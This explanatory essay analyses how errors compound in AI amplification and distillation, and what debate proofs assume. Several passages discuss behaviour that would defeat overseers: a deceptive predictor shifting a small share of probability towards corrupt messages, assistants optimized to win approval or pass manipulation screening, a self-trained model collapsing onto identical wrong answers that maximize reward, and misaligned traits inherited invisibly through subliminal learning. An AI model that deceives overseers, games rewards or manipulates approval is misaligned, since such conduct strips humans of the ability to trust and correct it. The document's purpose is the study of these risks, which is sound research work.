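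A machine can't consist only of error-correcting steps, because some of its parts have to combine different signals. Von Neumann therefore alternated working steps with majority votes. Three copies of the machinery built so far fed a layer of majority organs, which reduced the errors in the signals before the next working step. This design needs more reliable parts, because errors can enter during the vote as well as the working step. His proof requires each part's failure probability, ε, to be below 0.0073, so it doesn't cover parts that fail once in a hundred uses.

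In amplification, the working step is *H* combining replies and the clean-up is *H* taking the majority of three answers to each subquestion. If *H* never miscounts the votes, the recursion becomes

*e*(*d*) ≤ ε + *kL*(3*e*(*d* − 1)<sup>2</sup> − 2*e*(*d* − 1)<sup>3</sup>)

With ε = 0.01, *k* = 3 and *L* = 1, the bound settles at about 0.011 instead of passing 3 at the fifth level. This works for a tree of any depth and doesn't require *H* to depend less on the replies.

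The overhead is also lower than in von Neumann's construction, which roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra level. He called it impractical for that reason and moved on to a scheme that carries each message on a large bundle of wires. Distillation compresses each level into a single model before the next round begins, so the factor of three doesn't compound. *H* makes nine calls in each round instead of three.

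Some redundancy is unavoidable. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains a result by William Evans and Leonard Schulman on how much information survives a noisy step. If a part flips its yes-or-no output with probability ε, at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)<sup>2</sup> of the information about an input gets through. At ε = 0.01 that is 96% per step, but less than 2% after a hundred steps along a single path. Only extra paths can make up the loss, and with *k* inputs per part, they aren't enough once ε reaches 1/2 − 1/(2√*k*). *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites both this limit and a later proof that three-input parts can compute reliably at every ε below 1/6, so von Neumann's figure of 0.0073 was specific to his construction.

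### When the copies make the same mistake

All of this depends on the assumption that malfunctions are independent of one another and of the machine's state. Von Neumann made this assumption, though he remarked that dropping it would be a good deal more realistic.

The assumption is especially doubtful for a distilled model. Three calls to *X* use the same network, so any error about tunnelling costs that it learned in training is present in all three. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one frozen model as a maximally correlated ensemble. Voting can remove only the errors that come from differences in random sampling or in how *H* words the question.

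*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models voters whose error rates sometimes all rise at once because of a shared failure. Suppose, in this model, that each copy is wrong 1% of the time and that half of these errors come from questions every copy gets wrong. A majority vote among three copies removes nearly all the other errors but none of the shared ones, so the majority is wrong 0.51% of the time, compared with 0.03% if all the errors were independent. A vote among a thousand copies would still be wrong 0.5% of the time.

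The recursion multiplies that floor at every level. If a fixed share *s* of the errors is common to all copies, then for small errors voting roughly replaces *kL* with *kLs*. With three subquestions and *L* = 1, the errors still compound unless *s* is below one third. In the example *s* is one half, so voting slows the growth of the bound, but the bound still grows by a factor of at least 1.5 per round.

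Using different models instead of copies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers across larger collections of models, especially among the more accurate ones. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will survive a vote.

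*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of dependent errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. When errors are positively dependent, some error remains however large the committee is. Such a model can still help to choose how many votes to require when a false approval is worse than a false alarm. For example, a city might approve a signal change only if all nine assistants agree. It would sometimes reject a good change, and it would still approve a bad one if all nine were wrong.

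Long chains of voted steps can work when the errors are scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on voting at every step, and a theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) requires the correct answer at each step to be more likely than any single incorrect one by some margin γ. The number of samples needed per step then grows as 1/γ<sup>2</sup> but only as the logarithm of the chain's length. When the most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on some question, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of a large committee is almost always wrong.

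It also matters whether a failing model gives a wrong answer or no answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies networks in which each agent is either right or silent. Other agents can often fill a gap using their own information, and the theory predicts what fraction of a task stays unresolved. It doesn't cover confident errors or correlated failures. If a distilled model abstains when asked what a tunnel costs, *H* can at least ask someone else. Training the model to abstain might therefore lower *L* as well as ε, though *H* then needs another source for the answer.

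### Errors made on purpose

A vote can also fail because one of the voters is adversarial. Christiano addressed this case in a 2016 proposal called reliability amplification. It starts with a policy that is benign with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The goal is to combine several draws from that policy into one that fails much less often.

His procedure draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The agents then vote by approval, and the system picks at random from the most approved proposals. The probability of drawing two or more adversaries is of order ε<sup>2</sup>, small enough to ignore. The probability of drawing one is about 3ε, and choosing at random among the three proposals would bring the failure rate back to ε. So the scheme helps only if the two benign agents can recognize each other, or good proposals, better than chance.

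Christiano gives several reasons why this is harder than counting votes on a yes-or-no question. A question such as how to lay out a transit network has many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random, then unless they can negotiate, the good agents will almost never agree and the failure rate stays at 1%. Plans with many steps are harder still, because choosing one agent's first step may commit everyone to a plan that only that agent understands. The other two then have to learn the plan well enough to continue it without that agent. Arguing also takes time away from working on the problem.

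The adversary also has to be about as capable as the others. Two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose the argument, whatever the voting rules. Even if they could block its worst proposals, it could sway their choice between their own two proposals towards the one with a flaw too subtle for them to see.

So reliability costs capability, while ordinary amplification buys capability at the price of reliability. Christiano gives a condition for coming out ahead. Suppose a step of capability amplification gains Δ′ in capability and multiplies the failure rate by *R*′, while a step of reliability amplification loses Δ and divides the failure rate by *R*. The combination makes progress if

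Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

For example, if each capability step adds one unit of capability and makes failures four times as common, a reliability step that makes failures a hundred times rarer offsets about 3.3 capability steps. The reliability step is worth taking if it reduces capability by less than 3.3 units. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some procedure meets this condition, but "definitely not a sure thing". If none does, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

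Reliability amplification assumes that the chance of failure is small on every input. But on some inputs failure may be almost certain, so nearly every draw of the policy would fail. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, and measured security by how hard it is to find an input that causes these failures. If each round multiplied that difficulty, such inputs would be practically impossible to find after enough rounds.

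His example is an agent that malfunctions whenever it reads a certain phrase. If people in the tree see only small pieces of a document, an attacker can't simply put the phrase in the document. The attacker has to get someone in the tree to write it, which would be difficult if people varied their wording at random. A persuasive but wrong argument is a harder problem, because someone eventually has to evaluate it. In the worst case, it would also convince whoever checked the evaluation, and whoever checked that check, so no number of rounds would make it less dangerous.

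Christiano later concluded that splitting up the input could not solve the problem on its own. Even if it could, it would remove only the weaknesses that the model inherited from *H*. Weaknesses introduced by the learning process would remain, and each round of distillation can introduce more.

### Small on which questions?

So far ε has been the chance of a new error on the questions in the tree, but training measures the average error on the questions in the training set.

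Suppose one training question in 2,000 concerns switch motors, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its average error in training is 0.0005. If people in the tree are planning a railway and one in 20 of their questions concerns switch motors, the model's error rate on their questions is 0.05, a hundred times higher. In general, if no question is more than *C* times as common in the tree as in training, the average error in the tree is at most *C* times the average error in training. But *C* can be very large, and it is infinite if the tree includes a question that training never does.

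The tree's questions also depend on the model's own answers. If an assistant wrongly reports that a tunnel is wide enough for double-decker trains, *H* may then ask how many passengers such a train carries and how long they take to board. *H* would not have asked these questions if the assistant had answered correctly. Training data from conversations in which the early answers were right contain few questions of this kind, so after one mistake the model faces questions it has had little practice answering.

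Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, have long known about this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy influences its later inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. If the learner errs with probability ε on the situations the expert meets, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*<sup>2</sup>ε.

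A car that learns to steer by imitating a careful driver shows why the loss can grow with the square of the trip's length. Suppose a trip takes 1,000 steps and the learner errs once in 10,000 steps while in the middle of the road. If it stayed on the driver's route, it would make 0.1 errors per trip on average. But suppose its first error puts it on the verge, where the driver never went, and it stays lost for the rest of the trip. This happens on only about 10% of trips, but the car then loses 500 steps on average, so the expected loss is about 48 steps per trip. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

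*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) measures the error ε on the situations that the learner itself gets into. The extra cost over *T* steps is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In driving, if the expert can steer back onto the road within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows linearly with *T*. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in each situation that comes up, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

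A developer could do much the same for amplification by having *H* answer the subquestions that come up when the current model is in use. The order is awkward, however, because training starts at the bottom of the tree and the questions come from the top. The assistant that *H* uses in round six finished training in round five, before anyone knew what *H* would ask it. To keep ε small where it matters, the developer has to keep retraining the lower levels on questions that have just begun to come up at the upper levels, and better lower levels lead to new questions.

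Later theory makes the picture less bleak, at least within a single round. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a learner that minimizes the same logarithmic loss that language models use. Let *n* be the number of complete expert demonstrations, Π a finite set of policies that the learner chooses from, and *R* the largest total reward for an episode. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

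8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

The number of steps doesn't appear explicitly, but it can still enter through *R*, if every step carries its own reward, or through Π, if the learner needs a separate policy for each step. Neither happens when one network handles all the steps and only the final result is rewarded.

The proof compares the learner and the expert over whole episodes instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, they are in the same situations. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the expert's path as on the learner's, so the difference between training inputs and test inputs disappears. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with episode length. In simplified tests on language generation, it was also largely independent of length, although Foster and colleagues call those results more nuanced.

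A language model writes an answer one piece at a time, so writing a long report on tunnelling is itself an episode. The theorem gives some reason to think that ε for a whole answer need not grow with the answer's length. Applying the theorem to the tree is harder, because it would take complete records of exact trees with *H* at every node. In the 364-person example, that means 364 people's work for one data point. In practice the expert in each round is *H* assisted by the previous model, so even a perfect copy of the expert inherits that model's mistakes.

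The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the expert, but a model of fixed size may eventually be unable to match the amplified human. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can again grow with length when the model class does not contain the expert, and that efficient algorithms can only partly prevent this growth. Errors can grow even faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which they grow exponentially with the number of steps, however well the learner fits the expert's data.

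### Does an almost-aligned copy stay aligned?

The recursion counts wrong answers, but a model can be wrong about tunnelling costs without being dangerous. The safety argument depends on dangerous errors staying rare, and Christiano's critics doubt that a model's closeness to a human does much to ensure this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about aligning powerful AI, put this objection to Christiano at length in 2018.

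Yudkowsky saw an advantage in exact imitation. Suppose someone trains a system to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It's easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because its output would have only the properties that the programmer's would have.

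The risk from an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. If the copy were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller, Yudkowsky would still not expect a hidden transmitter. But if we know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could have a flaw they can't detect. Ordinary training gives us something much closer to this weaker guarantee than to the assurance that the copy is only slightly duller. Yudkowsky also thought that copying a person faithfully was harder than surpassing them, just as it is harder to imitate a particular Go master's style convincingly than to beat him. A system able to copy a person that well might be dangerous even before amplification began.

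Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said that his approach did not rely on it. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, not from imperfect copying in itself. He planned to start with weak agents that have no such pressures inside them and combine them in ways that add none. The imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place" and be much less intelligent than intended, but that would not make them hostile. In each round, a smarter overseer with some insight into the new model's workings would look for harmful side effects, and separate techniques would deal with worst-case behaviour. He said that if either of these proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

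They also disagreed about how easily one could catch a model that errs on purpose. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages and goes wrong if an adversary controls a billion of them. A deceptive predictor would then need to shift only about one part in a million of its probability towards corrupt messages. He estimated that exposing it by comparing it with real people would take millions of samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but he offered no method in the exchange. Average loss is a poor way to detect a discrepancy that small.

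In his own critique the same year, Stuart Armstrong objected mainly to the idea of "preserving alignment" rather than to distillation. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort mail, and a box-moving robot may be aligned only as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Each round of amplification gives the new model harder tasks and more options than the old one had. Even if ε were zero, showing that the new model would behave well on the old tasks with the old options wouldn't show that it will behave well on the new tasks with the new options.

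Armstrong also described how harmless errors could turn into something like deliberate ones. Suppose *H* runs several assistants on a problem and stops as soon as one produces a plan *H* likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces such a plan fastest. After a few rounds the assistants may have become very good at getting *H*'s approval, and *H* would have only those same assistants to help detect this. If *H* screens for manipulation, the process favours assistants that pass the screening. This can happen even if nobody intends any harm and each round copies the previous one very accurately.

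Christiano hoped to preserve corrigibility instead of a full set of human values. An assistant with slightly wrong values might have a reason to hide them, but one that is trying to help people and keep them in control has a reason to let them find and fix its flaws. If so, corrigibility would survive small copying errors and might even help correct them. Wei Dai, explaining this hope to Armstrong, added that corrigibility might turn out to be as hard to learn and as sensitive to error as values are.

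In terms of the recursion, this is a dispute about *L*, which neither side had measured. If a mostly corrigible tree detects a part that has gone bad and limits its effect, *kL* for dangerous errors could be below 1, even while ordinary factual mistakes multiply. If a single bad part can determine the answer above it, as an assistant skilled at persuasion might, then *L* is close to 1 and a few rounds are enough to lose any guarantee.

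## What have experiments with trained amplification shown?

To measure ε or *L*, researchers need a task with known answers, a model that keeps learning from its own amplified answers, and a way to identify wrong replies. The first experiment with trained amplification had most of this because it used puzzles that a short program can solve. Later experiments used human workers, whole novels and stronger language models. They were more realistic in some respects, but most made errors harder to count or left out distillation.

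### Five puzzles with a program in the human's place

One of the 2018 puzzles uses a shuffle of 64 items. The model X is given where the shuffle sends each item and must compute where a given item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. Christiano and colleagues wrote a program to play H. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, the program queries X for its position after 10, then for where 10 more shuffles would take an item from there. If the number of shuffles is odd, the program looks up the last one itself. The other four puzzles involve shortest routes through a network, chains of variable assignments, labelled trees and sums over patterns.

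X learned to predict the answers that the program assembled from X's own replies, without training on the true answers. H′ took over most of the work of splitting questions, so the program had to handle only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per puzzle. A model trained directly on the true answers needed tens of millions of them. Amplification solved all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than direct training, and used about twice as much computation per question.

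For the shuffle puzzle, the researchers plotted accuracy at each depth, which comes close to a direct test of the error recursion. The program relies on two replies, and a mistake in either makes the answer wrong, so *kL* is about 2. Questions about 32 to 63 shuffles have four levels below the root, which gives a bound of 31ε. The plots show both sources of error. X was always less accurate than the amplified program it was copying, and the amplified program was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level down, because it needed several correct replies at once. But the errors stayed small enough for X to learn the deepest questions.

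One likely reason is that X practised questions of every depth at once rather than in separate rounds, so its answers about 10 shuffles kept improving while it learned about 20. The puzzles grew from 8 items to 64, increasing in size only when X predicted at least 85% of its targets correctly. The program also consulted an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

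The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be. The program never split a question badly, and its basic lookups were always correct. The researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion appeared reasonably often, which avoided the mismatch between training questions and tree questions. So the experiment shows that distillation error can stay low enough for a tree with *kL* = 2 when the splitting is perfect and the training set covers the whole tree. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that it doesn't test whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

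The shortest-route puzzle is an exception to the earlier warning about circular questions. To find the first step from one point to another, the program first queries X with that same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either from X or by picking a random neighbouring point, checks that both points are adjacent to the start, and keeps the one closer to the destination. The program therefore tends to replace a bad first answer with a better one instead of reinforcing it. This puzzle needed the most queries, 24,000, but X learned it.

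### When people did the splitting

Experiments with people, none of which involved distillation, tested the part that the program had made easy. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes before passing the code and notes to someone who had never seen them. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems.

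The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. No one had time both to understand the problem and to find the bug, so a single early mistake spoiled everything after it. One participant recalled spending the whole ten minutes reading what others had tried. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans are cautious about the result because the players were inexperienced and many chains were short.

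In Ought's first experiments, people split up a task and combined the results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, so the organisation switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. In the new experiments, a judge who could read only 650 characters of a music review questioned two experts who had read all of it, one honest and one malicious. Other judges settled disputes about the experts' replies in the same way. These trees also grew large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, without producing an answer to the top-level question. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

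The organisation had another reason for the switch, which concerns distillation. If a learner can't copy a demonstration exactly, the demonstration doesn't show which inexact copy is better, so someone still has to define a distance between behaviours. Ought also tried to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions into smaller ones. The system answered about 30% of a set of questions that each require several web searches. On numerical estimates, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising, and language models have improved greatly since.

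In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had experts make one claim about each of 51 film reviews and build a small tree of supporting evidence for each claim. The analysis covers 49 of these claims, roughly half of them false. Human judges saw one step of a tree at a time, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% with one level of evidence and 69% with two.

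This apparent gain from depth is uncertain because Ought chose the scoring rule for each depth after seeing the judgments, and the results don't show whether accuracy differs significantly between one level and two. Under three other scoring rules, accuracy with two levels ranged from 55% to 67%. The rule that gave 69% relied on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step, because typical judges leaned towards "true" even on false claims, and averaging their judgments would have accepted more of those claims. Under one of the rules, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Adding more judges doesn't help much when most people miss the same omission.

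### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split a task that matters to people, summarizing novels, into smaller parts and trained a model to do them. A fixed program cut a novel into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages. Human labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They also picked the better of two summaries, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce the kind they preferred.

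The researchers used the same model at every level of the tree, but never trained it to summarize a whole book in one step, which would have required a model that could read far more text at once. The program still had to run the whole tree for each new book, so the experiment doesn't test whether a single model can learn to produce the tree's final output directly without adding new errors.

Labelers who had read 40 popular books from 2020 rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as human-written summaries sometimes did, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. Its final summaries also scored significantly lower than its summaries on any individual task in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level.

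The drop can't be converted into a value for *L*, because the two sets of ratings followed different standards. Inside the tree, labelers compared a summary only with the text the model had received, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a faulty summary therefore got a good rating. The people who gave the final ratings knew the book, so they counted errors from all levels.

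This design also made errors hard to catch. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. Without enough context, the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up, seeing only the summary, would have no particular reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues wanted labelers and models to be able to consult the original text, but their models could process only 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time.

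The recursion in the previous section used the same ε at every level, but in this experiment the training signal got worse at higher levels. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so feedback was noisiest where the inputs had passed through the most steps. A model trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model got noticeably lower ratings than the one before it at every level. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. More training on summarizing the original passages usually improved the summaries one level up, which suggests working on the lower levels first.

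The researchers also noticed that, after repeated reinforcement learning, the model drifted towards summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects". From then on, they started each new round from the latest model trained on human examples, not from the previous round's reinforcement-learning model. This presumably limited how far such habits could build up, but it also means the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each round continued from the last.

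### A million moves without an error

The longest error-free chain of steps comes from an experiment with no training. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it led every alternative by three votes, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

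If each call is wrong once in 1,000 times and the errors are independent, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the error rate to about one in a billion per move, or a 0.1% chance of an error over the whole puzzle. A single unchecked chain with the same error rate per call would almost certainly fail within several thousand moves. In the relay experiment, each player continued from the previous player's work, and nobody independently repeated it.

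Most errors were scattered. On 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, when the researchers kept replies that were very long or badly formatted, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

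The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The position on the pegs contains everything needed to choose the next move, and the strategy leaves exactly one correct choice, so votes could be counted by exact match. That wouldn't work for two differently worded opinions about a transit system. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only execution, not insight, by which they mean coming up with a plan. In preliminary experiments they also let the models vote on how to split a problem, and got promising results on multiplying large numbers. That is closer to amplification, though multiplication also has a known answer and a well-known way to split it.

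### Training on the majority's answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on its own votes. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and reinforcement learning rewarded every answer that matched the most common one for that problem. The vote corresponds to amplification and reinforcement learning to distillation. The setup has no counterpart to the human, and the correct answers were used only to test the model.

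At first this worked surprisingly well. Accuracy on new problems roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets its peak matched the same model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training longer on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to every question. Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because 32 identical answers agree perfectly even when they are wrong.

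*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another small model, trained on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, and both answers earned the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward, a model's most likely answer eventually ends up with all the probability, whether it is right or wrong.

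The recursion introduces new errors when the model fails to copy its target, but these failures occurred while the model matched its target almost perfectly. The target was the model's own output, so it changed as the model did. A developer who tracked only the gap between the model and its amplified version would have seen the gap close as the model became useless.

When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed, training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the target at every step added little beyond a single round of voting. Amplification might gain more from repetition, because *H* can bring in new information by splitting a question differently or rejecting a bad reply, while a vote only selects among answers the model already gives. The experiment shows that early gains are poor evidence that later rounds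 will be safe, but it doesn't show that repeated amplification must collapse.

The researchers could also avoid the collapse by stopping training before it began. Performance peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so they could find the peak with correct answers to just 1% of the training problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. Amplification is meant for questions whose answers nobody has, so a developer would have to watch for a collapse on easier questions and assume that performance on harder ones doesn't collapse sooner.

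Other remedies make it harder for a model to agree with itself when it is wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reported the same sharp decline in three Qwen models, but a variant that also used rephrased versions of each question stayed stable. This stability is an experimental result that the reward doesn't guarantee, since a model that answered 0 to everything would also agree with itself on rephrased questions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the sample and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still haven't settled when training works without access to correct answers.

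### Traits that the training data don't show

In all of these experiments, someone could in principle have found the problem by reading the model's answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a less visible kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic set-up, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A student model trains on these lists, which never mention cats. When someone later asks the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

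The trait could also be harmful. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit misalignment from a misaligned teacher even if every training example is safe. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that filtering the data by meaning may not prevent this, because the text contains nothing suspicious to remove.

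Suppose the current assistant in amplification has come to favour one construction company. It helps to produce thousands of correct answers about timetables and platform widths, and the next model learns to reproduce them exactly, so distillation error on those questions is zero. The next model might still recommend that company when asked who should dig the tunnel, and *H* could read every training answer without seeing a problem. The risk is presumably lower if *H* writes the answers, and higher if H′ generates them and no human wording comes between the current assistant and the next model.

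But the effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it wasn't observed when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument about a single training step. If both models start from the same parameters, a step that makes the student imitate the teacher on unrelated data also tends to move it towards the teacher's trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* studied what happens over many steps, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. In amplification, teacher and student could easily share a starting point, because the obvious way to train each new model is to start from the previous one or from a common ancestor.

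The training method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the student learns a particular direction in its internal activity, which has much the same effect as the teacher's instruction. In its experiments, subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank training, and not when training could adjust all of the model's parameters freely. Low-rank training uses less compute and restricts how far the parameters can change. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether this explains the GPT results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by changing the starting model or the training method, though either change might make distillation more expensive.

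Inherited traits can also be benign. Christiano hoped that corrigibility would survive imperfect copying, and a mechanism that passes on a fondness for cats might also pass on a willingness to accept correction. But the standard experiment covers only one round of distillation, so it doesn't show what happens to either kind of trait over many rounds. If each round passed on half of a trait's strength, about a thousandth would remain after ten rounds. Each round could instead strengthen the trait if *H* preferred answers from assistants that have it.

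## What do the proofs about debate assume about the players and the judge?

Debate has more theory behind it than amplification does. Since 2018, researchers have proved a series of theorems about which questions a limited judge can settle by listening to two much stronger players. Each theorem assumes that the players and the judge have particular abilities. The later theorems drop some of the least realistic assumptions, but usually add a condition on the argument itself.

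### Why one line of argument can be enough

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a debater can give this program a solution to check, it can settle any question in the class NP, such as whether any timetable meets a list of requirements. If an opponent can reply, it can probably settle more questions, and still more with further turns. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

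The standard example of a PSPACE problem is to decide whether a formula like this one is true:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* or *y*) and (*z* = *y*)

Each letter stands for "true" or "false". The formula means that there is a value of *x* such that, for every value of *y*, some value of *z* makes both parts true. Alice argues that the formula is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Alice picks *x*, Bob picks *y*, Alice picks *z*, and the judge puts in the three values and checks whether both parts are true.

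Because the formula is true, Alice can always win this game if she plays optimally. She makes *x* true, which satisfies the first part, and then sets *z* equal to Bob's *y*. If she mistakenly makes *x* false, Bob makes *y* false too, and the first part fails. If she had to pick *z* before Bob picked *y*, the formula would be false, and Bob would win by choosing the opposite of *z*.

There are eight ways to fill in three letters, and the judge checks one. With 100 letters there would be more than 10<sup>30</sup>, and the judge would still check only one. The proof by Irving and his co-authors takes two lines because it relies on the textbook theorem that a program can quickly translate any PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind.

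The translation works by repeated halving, which is easier to see in another of their examples, counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512. If she correctly says 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, where there are only 75, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice can choose which half contains the error, but at least one must. After ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a long computation, Alice gives the computer's state at the halfway point, Bob picks the half with the error, and they repeat this, so a computation of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes only *n* rounds.

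This result needs three assumptions:

1. **The players have unlimited computing power.** Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and finding out may take as much work as answering the original question.
2. **They play perfectly.** If Bob picks the wrong half once, everything Alice says afterwards can be true, and she wins with a false answer. A Bob who picks wrongly 1% of the time would miss a single lie in about 10% of ten-round debates and 63% of hundred-round debates.
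3. **The judge is right about the last step.** If the judge believes that 1,023 is prime, Alice can put her extra prime there and win.

The judge doesn't have to read much, however. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge must read. In its method, Alice writes out the result of every elementary logical operation in a computation, and Bob points to a result that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's result there and the two inputs. For a computation with *s* operations, this takes log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million operations.

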